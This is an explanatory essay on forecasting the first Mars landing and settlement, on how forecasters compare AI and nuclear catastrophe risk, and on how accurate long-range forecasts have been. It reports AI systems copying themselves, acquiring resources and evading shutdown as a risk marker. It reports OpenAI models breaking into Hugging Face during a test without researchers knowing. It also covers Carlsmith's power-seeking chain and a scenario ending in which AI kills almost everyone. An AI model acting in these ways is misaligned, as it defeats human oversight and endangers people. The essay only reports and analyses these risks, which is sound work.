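A forecaster can correct a project's target date by assuming that the project will keep running late at the same rate. Musk has given several dates for the first people on Mars, including 2024, according to a Guardian headline that Metaculus lists, and 2025, according to Improve the News' *Will humans land on Mars by*.

| When Musk gave the date | First people on Mars |
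|---|---|
| September 2016 | Within 10 years, so by September 2026 |
| September 2024 | In 4 years, so September 2028 |
| November 2025 | Possibly 2029, more likely 2031 |
| July 2026 | Within 5 years, so by July 2031 |

Suppose the announced date moves $s$ months later for every month that passes. If the announced wait is now $w$, the real wait is

$$W=\frac{w}{1-s}$$

Between September 2016 and July 2026, 118 months passed and the landing date moved 58 months later, so $s$ is 0.49. At that rate, the remaining 60 months should take about 118, which puts the landing in May 2036, the year a child born in 2026 turns 10.

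The result depends heavily on the starting point. Between September 2024 and July 2026, the landing date slipped 34 months in 22 months, so $s$ is above 1. At that rate the landing gets further away every month and never happens. Measuring from November 2025 instead gives almost no delay and a landing in 2031. The ten-year record is the most sensible choice because it averages over good and bad periods, but it still covers only one project. The method also assumes that someone eventually finishes the work, so it could not have given a correct date for NASA's asteroid visit, which never happened.

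Delays to a Mars mission also come in large steps, because the low-energy route to Mars opens for only a few weeks about every 26 months. In 2025 Musk gave even odds that a Starship would leave for Mars in 2026, and in July 2026 he still hoped to send the first supplies there by the end of the year. The route opened in late October, before SpaceX had shown that it could refuel a ship, so the next chance is in late 2028. A crew expected to land in spring 2036 would have to leave around mid-2035, and missing that departure by a month would delay the landing by about two years.

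Optimistic managers are not always to blame for delays. In *Forever Mars*, Day reviews predictions since those of the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and notes that the earliest possible date for a Mars mission may get later the more people study it. Von Braun thought harder about the engineering than later writers did, but he had much less data about Mars and about how spaceflight affects people.

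### From a landing to a self-sustaining settlement

Even a perfect correction for delays would date only the landing. To estimate the chance of a settlement, a forecaster can list what it requires and multiply the probabilities, as Martin Hellman did for nuclear war:

$$P(\text{all})=P(A_1)\times P(A_2\mid A_1)\times P(A_3\mid A_1,A_2)\times\cdots$$

The vertical bar means "assuming that", so each probability after the first is the chance of meeting a requirement if people have met the earlier ones. The numbers in this example, for Mars by 2100, are invented.

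| Requirement | Chance, if people have met the earlier ones | Chance of getting this far | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships can carry a crew to Mars and land it safely | 80% | 80% | Crewed landing |
| Life support works for years at a time | 75% | 60% | |
| Someone pays for supply flights for decades | 50% | 30% | Permanently staffed base |
| Shielding makes radiation safe enough for a lifetime | 70% | 21% | |
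| Women can have healthy children in Mars's gravity | 50% | 10.5% | Settlement with children |
| The settlement can make everything it needs | 20% | 2.1% | Self-sustaining settlement |

Although five of the six requirements have at least an even chance, the self-sustaining settlement is about 38 times less likely than the landing because it needs all six requirements to be met, not just the first.

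A Mars base camp would be hard to transport because of its size. In Georgia Tech's *Humans on Mars*, an engineer named Braun compares the Curiosity rover, which is the size of a small car, with the series of two-storey houses that a base camp would need. Musk points to the size of Starship, which he says can put 100 tonnes on the Moon and was designed by SpaceX to build cities, as iXBT's *Это не какая-то крошечная штучка, которая садится на Луну* (2026) reports. Radiation shielding makes transport harder because it adds mass to every flight, though settlers could probably cover their homes with Martian soil.

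Life support on a base depends on long-term funding. A crew on a short visit can bring spare parts, but a base needs machines that run for years or a steady supply of replacements, and somebody has to pay for the flights. A recession, a change of government or a fatal accident could end that funding. Starship now earns money by launching satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet service. Matija Renčelj of the European Space Policy Institute sees the rocket mainly as a business tool and thinks SpaceX increasingly puts the market ahead of its original vision. Satellite launches provide a reliable income, but they don't create a commercial reason to live on Mars.

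Reproduction is the requirement with the least evidence. Gravity on Mars is about three-eighths as strong as on Earth. *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars* (2019) argues that this would probably damage people's health in the long run and might reduce their fertility. Scientists have done little research on pregnancy in weak gravity, and nobody knows whether Martian gravity is enough for a child's bones and muscles to develop normally. The 50% in the table reflects this lack of evidence.

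Self-sufficiency is the most demanding requirement. Contrary Research, an investment research firm, points out that Mars has frozen water and nearly every element needed for food, fuel and plastics. But a settlement would struggle to make its own medicines, computer chips and the machines that produce them, because on Earth those industries rely on suppliers in many countries.

A chain like this can easily give too low an estimate. People who list many requirements tend to give each a moderate probability, even when meeting one makes the next much more likely. A society that has kept a Mars base running for 50 years has probably solved many other problems too. If each of the last five requirements had a 90% chance instead, the chance of a self-sustaining settlement would be 47%. The table also covers only Mars, and people might first build a self-sustaining settlement on the Moon or in rotating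 space stations that imitate Earth's gravity.

### What forecasters expect

Metaculus has a question close to each of the four milestones.

| Event | Metaculus forecast | Date of the forecast | Age a child born in 2026 turns that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First people land on Mars | Median January 2044 | October 2025 | 18 |
| Permanent settlement on the Moon lasts one year | Median August 2040 | November 2024 | 14 |
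| First baby born away from Earth | Median October 2057 | Early 2025 | 31 |
| Sustainable presence beyond Earth by 2100 | 40% chance | November 2025 | 74 |

The Mars date comes from 379 forecasters and appears beside the question *When will the first tourist land on Mars?* (Kostas, 2022). Together, they give a 25% chance of a landing by November 2036 and a 75% chance by May 2057. If the probability rises evenly between the 25% point and the median, they give a little over a one-in-three chance that anyone will land by the end of 2039, as NASA hoped in 2017. Only 34 forecasters estimated when China will first land people on Mars, and their median is July 2046 (casens, 2022).

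The Moon settlement has the earlier date, although Metaculus users expected no more than two or three people to be on the Moon at once in 2030. The event in Metaculus' *When will the first baby be born away from Earth?* (2020) is easier to achieve than a settlement with children, since a single birth on a space station would presumably count. Even so, its 82 forecasters give an 11% chance that no such birth will happen before 2120.

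The 40% forecast in *Will humans have a sustainable off-world presence by 2100?* (Pshyeah, 2018) is far above the 2.1% in the invented chain. With an 80% chance of a landing, the five later requirements would need to average 87% to produce it. Forecasters may be more optimistic than the example, may be counting the Moon and space stations, or may read "sustainable" as something less than full independence from Earth. Their forecast also isn't very stable. It was 58% in October 2024 and fell 18 points in about 13 months, even though a single year should rarely change the prospects for 2100 much.

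Smaller groups give less reliable answers. On a page by Greg (2016), 19 forecasters give SpaceX an 80% chance of landing an uncrewed craft on Mars before 2035, a 40% chance of landing a person, and a 20% chance of landing a person and bringing them home. But the 379 forecasters give only a 25% chance that anyone will have landed by November 2036. A crewed SpaceX landing before 2035 can't be more likely than a landing by anyone by that later date, so the two forecasts conflict, and the larger group's deserves more weight.

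In June 2026, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave SpaceX less than a 20% chance of sending people to Mars by 2030, according to Fortune. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus had put the chance of SpaceX landing people there before 2030 at 0.1%. A crew could leave before the deadline and land after it, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Betting against an unlikely event ties up a trader's money for years for a small profit, so market prices for such events often stay too high.

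Specialists have long disagreed about when people will land on Mars. Before NASA's Curiosity rover reached the planet, Smithsonian magazine put the question to a group of experts. Half said the 2030s, and the rest were far less optimistic. In November 2025 Robert Zubrin, a long-standing advocate of Mars missions, still expected the first one in about 2030, while the writer Seth Abramson thought the 2040s or 2050s were the earliest possible time and ruled out any significant settlement.

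### Whether a settlement would make people safer

Advocates mostly argue that a second home would protect humanity from extinction. "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs," SpaceX wrote in its prospectus, according to Fortune (2026). An asteroid that hit Earth would not hit Mars, so a settlement there could help humanity survive, but only if it could sustain itself. A base that depended on supplies from Earth would fail soon after its suppliers died.

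Advocates and sceptics differ most on how soon people could build a settlement beyond Earth. *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars* reports that Musk expected colonies as early as the 2050s, and that the astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell estimated it would take 50 to 100 years for substantial numbers of people to be living in self-sustaining towns. An Australian academic writing in The Conversation thinks a truly self-sustaining colony is centuries away. The academic also believes that trying to build one could make people less safe, because it would give a few individuals and companies immense power, and because technology that can move massive objects in space could also direct them at Earth.

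Gonzalez makes a more modest case for optimism. SpaceX's engineers gain experience quickly because they build, fly, fail and try again, and the Moon is close enough for them to find problems before they risk a crew on the way to Mars. This is a good reason to expect transport to improve, but it is little reason to expect progress with reproduction, where a failure would harm a child and no responsible programme could learn by repeated trial and error.

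Cost may also keep settlements small. The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will a trip to Mars be available to the general public* (2024) is that a fare will fall below an average American worker's yearly pay in 2117. Only 25 people answered, but if they are right, a child born in 2026 would be 91 before an ordinary worker could afford to move.

### Whether superintelligence would bring settlement forward

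All these estimates change if machines do the work. In one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, people keep control of superintelligent AI and begin to "terraform and settle the solar system" around 2030, when a child born in 2026 would be about 4.

The argument depends on how fast a robot economy could grow. The human economy doubles about every 20 years, but a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. *AI 2027* therefore suggests that robots and the factories that build them could double in a year or less, as long as raw materials last. After a decade, an economy that doubles every year is about 1,000 times as large, compared with 1.4 times for one that doubles every 20 years. Such an economy could easily pay for a city on Mars, and robots could build it before anyone arrived. Jim Cantrell, who was on SpaceX's founding team, also expects robots to prepare the company's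 settlements before people arrive.

This requires superintelligence to arrive soon, robots to multiply as fast as software improves, and people to stay in control. In the scenario's other ending, the AI kills almost everyone in 2030 and its robots spread through the solar system, but no humans settle there.

Some steps would remain slow even with superintelligent help. A pregnancy takes nine months and a child takes nearly two decades to grow up, so nobody could have seen a generation grow up healthy on Mars by 2035. Better biology or rotating habitats might remove the need to wait, but parents would still have to trust these advances with their children. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's writers, describes the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, and most of the team expected events to move more slowly.

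Slower versions of the argument still matter for 2100. Suppose there is a 40% chance that people will have a superintelligence under their control by 2070, and that this would give them a 50% chance of a self-sustaining settlement by the end of the century. Otherwise the chance is the 2.1% from the earlier chain. The total is

$$0.4\times 50\%+0.6\times 2.1\%\approx 21\%$$

Almost all of that comes from the futures with superintelligence. Halving the 40% would cut the total to about 12%, while doubling the chance of success without AI would add only about one percentage point. A forecaster who accepts numbers like these should revise the estimate for settlements more after a surprise in AI research than after a successful Starship flight.

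## AI and nuclear war as rated by the same people

The surveys of AI researchers and the 2024 study of nuclear risk had different participants and covered different events, so comparing their figures doesn't show which danger is greater. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked one group about both dangers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters in the group thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but AI was about five times as likely to cause human extinction.

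### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the experts worked on AI or nuclear weapons, while others studied extinction risks in general or worked in other fields. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, a research director at the institute, says the team spent about six months on definitions. In earlier writing, a risk from AI could mean anything from annoyance to human extinction.

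The team defined two outcomes for each danger. A catastrophe kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, and an extinction kills everyone or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. A tenth of today's population is more than 800 million, about 80 times the threshold in the 2024 nuclear study. The nuclear questions covered attacks by terrorists as well as states but, as the Forecasting Research Institute explains, left out accidental detonations, weapons tests and accidents at power plants.

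Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts and worked in mixed teams of superforecasters and experts, where they compared reasons, tried to persuade one another and revised their numbers. The institute offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and forecast accurately.

For dates after 2030, participants scored points for predicting how the experts and superforecasters would answer, much as in the 2024 nuclear study. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, calls this reciprocal scoring and says there is too little evidence to tell whether people who do well at it are also better at forecasting events decades away.

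### What the two groups answered

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of people | 4% | 8% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The same 88 superforecasters rated both dangers, so only their column compares the two as seen by the same people. In the other column, about 30 AI experts rated AI and 13 nuclear experts rated nuclear weapons. People may study a danger because they already fear it, which would inflate both groups' estimates. There is little sign of this for nuclear catastrophe, since 45 experts in other fields gave the same median as the nuclear experts, 8%.

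The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes together, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Superforecasters gave 9% and 1%.

The order of the two dangers also depends on the date.

| Superforecasters' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
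| Nuclear catastrophe | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear risk divided by AI risk | 50 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The nuclear figures come to a fairly steady 0.04% to 0.07% a year. The AI figures start at about 0.001% a year and rise to almost 0.04% a year between 2030 and 2050. One would expect this pattern if a nuclear war could start at any time but dangerous AI has to be built first.

The nuclear rate also looks too high compared with the 2024 study, in which superforecasters gave about a 0.05% chance per year of nuclear weapons killing 10 million people. That is almost the same rate for a far smaller disaster. Both rates can be about right only if nearly every nuclear war that killed 10 million people would go on to kill 800 million.

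Dividing each group's estimated chance of extinction by its estimated chance of catastrophe shows roughly how likely the group thinks a catastrophe is to end in extinction. For nuclear weapons, the result is about 2% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. For AI, it is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts.

The main uncertainty about nuclear extinction is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause one, while others doubted that a global war would. The models are untested, and their results depend on how many weapons explode, where, and in which season. Experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed about twofold for nuclear catastrophe but more than sevenfold for extinction, so the institute suspects that they disagreed more about nuclear winter than about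 the chance of war.

Participants who thought nuclear extinction very unlikely pointed out that a war would probably spare much of the Southern Hemisphere, and that people live in places nobody would bomb, such as remote Pacific islands. Sceptics about AI argued similarly that a hostile AI would gain little from hunting down remote communities. The argument is weaker for AI, because a nuclear war ends when the weapons stop falling, but an AI that had defeated everyone else could hunt down the survivors slowly or use up resources they needed.

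Participants stopped updating these forecasts on 31 October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. That autumn, many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, the scenario participants mentioned most. The AI figures may therefore be too low and the nuclear ones too high, even by the forecasters' own methods.

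People also find it hard to state very small probabilities reliably. In a public survey run alongside the tournament, people gave answers about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expects a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had more settled views or more practice with probabilities, but nobody has tested this. The comparison between AI and nuclear war is probably more reliable than either figure alone, because people answered both questions in the same format.

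When asked how they would divide resources for reducing these risks, both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers. But when asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the largest share. They may have thought that nuclear war deserved more total spending but that AI was more neglected.

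### Why debate left the groups apart

The organisers hoped that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would lead to agreement, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

The format may have been partly to blame. One participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, by which time the original reasoning had faded. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, versus 9% of the superforecasters.

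Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for why participants still disagreed after sharing evidence. Sharing it should have brought them closer together if they had weighed it impartially. People who look for support for what they already believe can keep disagreeing indefinitely, especially when no result will embarrass them for decades. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first finding is ambiguous, since someone who sincerely believes the danger is decades away would make the same forecasts.

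A third possibility is that people disagree about how fragile the world is. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. If this is the explanation, arguments about AI alone would do little to change their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested these explanations with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the questions, and Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments well. Their forecasts still hardly changed, which makes poor discussion a less convincing explanation for the tournament's result.

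They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. The best one was an independent body such as METR concluding that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, but even that was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from about 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only about a 1% chance.

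That 1% now looks low. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it, according to the Greek business site Insider.gr, which cites a Bloomberg article. The incident doesn't meet the whole condition, but it involves some of the same abilities.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. A very bad outcome could be extinction, or a fall of at least half in the population along with a large drop in wellbeing. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, which matters greatly to someone born in 2026.

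Reciprocal scoring only weakly favours the superforecasters. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts gave 3%, far below the 12% for AI experts as a whole, but this fifth was only five people. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. The superforecasters led because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

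### Estimates before and since the tournament

In an informal survey at a conference in Oxford in 2008, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. People quoted this figure for years, but it is now mainly of historical interest. The respondents gave superintelligent AI a 5% chance of killing a billion people and a 5% chance of causing extinction, so they apparently thought that an AI that killed a billion people would kill everyone.

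In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war. That ratio of 100 to 1 is far larger than the superforecasters' 5 to 1 for extinction. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, since it includes anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

AI Impacts asks researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for 2023. In December 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio. Across this question and two other wordings of it, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

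These answers can't be compared directly with the tournament's because the question as quoted sets no deadline, and people could permanently lose control of their future without anyone dying. A researcher could also give a 10% estimate without extinction being their main worry. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern.

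Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AI catastrophe, using the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' answers assuming slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. The answers without either assumption come from Insider.gr.

| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
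|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The superforecasters' figure for 2100 has barely changed from 2.13% in 2022, although their figure for 2030 is ten times as high as it was then. The experts' figure for 2100 is less than half the 12% given by the tournament's experts. AI progress is unlikely to have reassured experts, so the figure is probably lower because LEAP recruited a different and broader set of them.

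The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, but the published results do not give a separate figure for nuclear war. If AI advances rapidly, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk this century to AI, more than to all other causes combined, including nuclear war. If AI advances slowly, its share is about 30%.

Estimates are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave each of 18 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).

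LEAP used a similarly low threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Its median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it does happen, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. That makes the chance by 2031 about 15% for all kinds of AI accident and misuse together. The 272 experts were clearly more pessimistic than LEAP's, unless many of them had intangible harms in mind.

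Some current and former employees of the leading AI companies give even higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from autumn 2026. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people know the technology very well, but journalists are more likely to quote alarmed researchers than others, so these figures can't be treated as a median.

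### What makes the two dangers hard to compare

A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive can't be compared with a forecast of nuclear war, because a nuclear war is always harmful and superintelligence may not be. People who agree about the arrival can disagree widely about the harm. In the institute's study of 22 people, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%, but their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by the same date differed more than 150-fold.

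After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%.

Nuclear forecasters have a historical record to work from, but they disagree about how to use it. Most of the tournament's participants counted no past catastrophes, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far below the threshold. Others counted wartime uses, which gave one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether they treated the two bombings as one. One team found that such choices could change the estimate tenfold or more. Participants with higher forecasts tended to put more weight on Cold War near misses. The effects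 of a single explosion are well known, although nuclear winter is not well understood.

There has never been an AI catastrophe on this scale, so forecasters have to reason from arguments about how one might happen. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did so with a chain like Martin Hellman's for nuclear war. Hadshar lists the first four steps, each assuming the ones before:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
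|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it look attractive to use | 40% |
| It seeks power in ways that do serious damage, such as more than $1 trillion | 65% |

Multiplying these gives about 14%. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5%, so he thought most such damage would be less severe than that. The calculation makes disagreements easier to locate, but every number in it is a judgement, whereas Hellman could at least count crises for his early steps.

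### Where AI and nuclear risk meet

A computer could give a false warning of attack, or help a government choose targets so quickly that leaders have little time to think. In September 2022 a team of Metaculus' professional forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would make neural networks, the technology behind current AI, an essential part of its nuclear command systems by the start of 2028, and a 15% chance that China would do the same (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022, *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*). Uses that counted included choosing targets, planning missile paths and cleaning up noisy signals.

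These figures understate how likely the forecasters thought such use was, because the question also required credible public reports by 2038. One forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of adopting the technology and a 35% chance that the public would find out, for a combined chance of 21%. For China, the same forecaster gave 70% and 15%, or about 10% combined. This forecaster therefore thought China was more likely to adopt the technology, even though its published figure was lower. The team expected limited uses at first, perhaps with older systems checking the results, so adoption wouldn't necessarily mean that a machine could launch weapons.

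War could also increase the danger from AI. The worried group in the institute's study said that a year-long war between major powers before 2030 would greatly change their estimate of AI risk. Karger thinks this may be because governments would rush to build more powerful systems. Fear of a rival's AI might in turn make war more likely. The tournament's nuclear forecasters listed the effect of advanced AI among their main uncertainties.

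Some forecasters count the same disaster as both an AI catastrophe and a nuclear war. LEAP's participants named nuclear escalation triggered by AI as one way that AI could kill a tenth of humanity, alongside engineered diseases and autonomous weapons. In Samotsvety (2024), one member of the forecasting team gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance that AI would then cause a million deaths, and a 20% chance of such a toll without superintelligence. The combined chance of that toll is 40%, but only if wars fought with AI count. Other members gave estimates as low as 1%.

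Adding an AI forecast to a nuclear war forecast can therefore overstate the total risk. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and nuclear weapons have a 4% chance. If a fifth of the AI risk comes from nuclear wars that AI would set off, and the nuclear forecast already includes those wars, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 8%, not 9%.

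## How accurate long-range and AI forecasts have been

Experts on AI and nuclear war give probabilities of catastrophe that differ tenfold or more, so it would help to know whose past forecasts were accurate. One good test of forecasts about nuclear weapons covers 25 years, but the best tests of AI forecasts cover about three years or less. Most forecasters in those AI tests expected less progress than occurred.

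### How to score a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap that also decides LEAP's prizes. If a forecaster gives an event the probability $f$, the score is

$$(f-x)^2$$

where $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. One who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

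Suppose five countries might build nuclear weapons within 25 years, and one of them does.

| Forecaster | Chance given to the country that does | Chance given to each of the others | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist | 60% | 5% | 0.034 |
| Someone who gives all five the same chance | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Someone who expects no change | 0% | 0% | 0.20 |

The specialist's average is $(0.4^2+4\times 0.05^2)/5=0.034$. But someone who knows nothing about the subject can score below 0.25 by predicting no change. When events are rare, a low score therefore means little unless we compare it with a simple rule's score.

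Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, because the outcome is unknown. Until we know it, we can score only the forecaster's probabilities for earlier dates. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 10% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2100. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the 10% earns a good score, but that is very little evidence about whether the 60% is accurate. Even in 2100, a single outcome will be weak evidence of who forecasts well.

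### Nuclear forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the best long-range test so far in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list, and also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group specialised in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group in border disputes.

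India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea first did so in 2006. Two of these countries were on both lists, so 5 of the 42 nuclear questions came true within 25 years. Nine of the 40 border questions came true in the same period.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. The first predicts no change. The second gives every candidate the same probability of change, equal to the frequency that actually occurred. This second rule is hard to beat because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

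| Average Brier score | No change | True frequency | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

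Over five years, nuclear specialists only tied with the simple rules, because hardly anything had changed. Over 10 and 25 years, they clearly beat both the rules and the generalists. On average, specialists gave a 72% chance to the candidate countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% from generalists. When specialists gave an event more than a 50% chance, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

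Both groups beat the simple rules when forecasting border changes, but specialists did no better than generalists. Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely reason is that scientists understand what it takes to build a nuclear bomb much better than anyone understands why states break up. Superintelligence fits neither case well, because it is a technology whose development observers can follow, but nobody knows what building it requires.

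These results show that some 25-year forecasts can be useful, which some sceptics had denied, but not that most are. The researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and the samples were tiny. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Most of those who gave at least 10% for five years also raised their figure for longer periods by less than the compounding formula for a constant risk implies.

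In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Nuclear specialists gave an average of 11% and the others 18%. No one used a nuclear weapon in that time, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. Tetlock and colleagues note that we will never know whether the true risk in those years was 5% a year or a billion times smaller.

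The specialists gave 40% for the century to 2097 and the other group gave 42%, so knowing which group did better up to 2022 doesn't help in choosing a forecast for 2097. The specialists' figure is about 0.5% a year, roughly twice the rate that the median expert gave in 2024 for a nuclear catastrophe, though a catastrophe is far less likely than the use of one weapon.

For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score, which is $-\ln f$ when an event given probability $f$ happens. If a war breaks out, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, barely different from the 1.00 for one who gave it 0.01%. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2, a difference that should matter to people who must prepare for a war.

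### AI results that forecasters thought unlikely

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also answered questions about the next few years, and the outcomes of 38 of these are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that participants gave to the actual results on four AI tests.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
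| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Unlikely outcomes sometimes happen, and these four surprises aren't fully independent, because a model that improves on one test usually improves on others. But all four were in the same direction, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts on each.

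The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.6 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individuals in both were less accurate than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuing trend. The group median was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend. This supports using trends to forecast two or three years ahead, though many of the questions concerned rare events or slow changes, where simple rules do best.

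The biggest miss was in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. On 8 September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which it had found with 10,000 AI agents.

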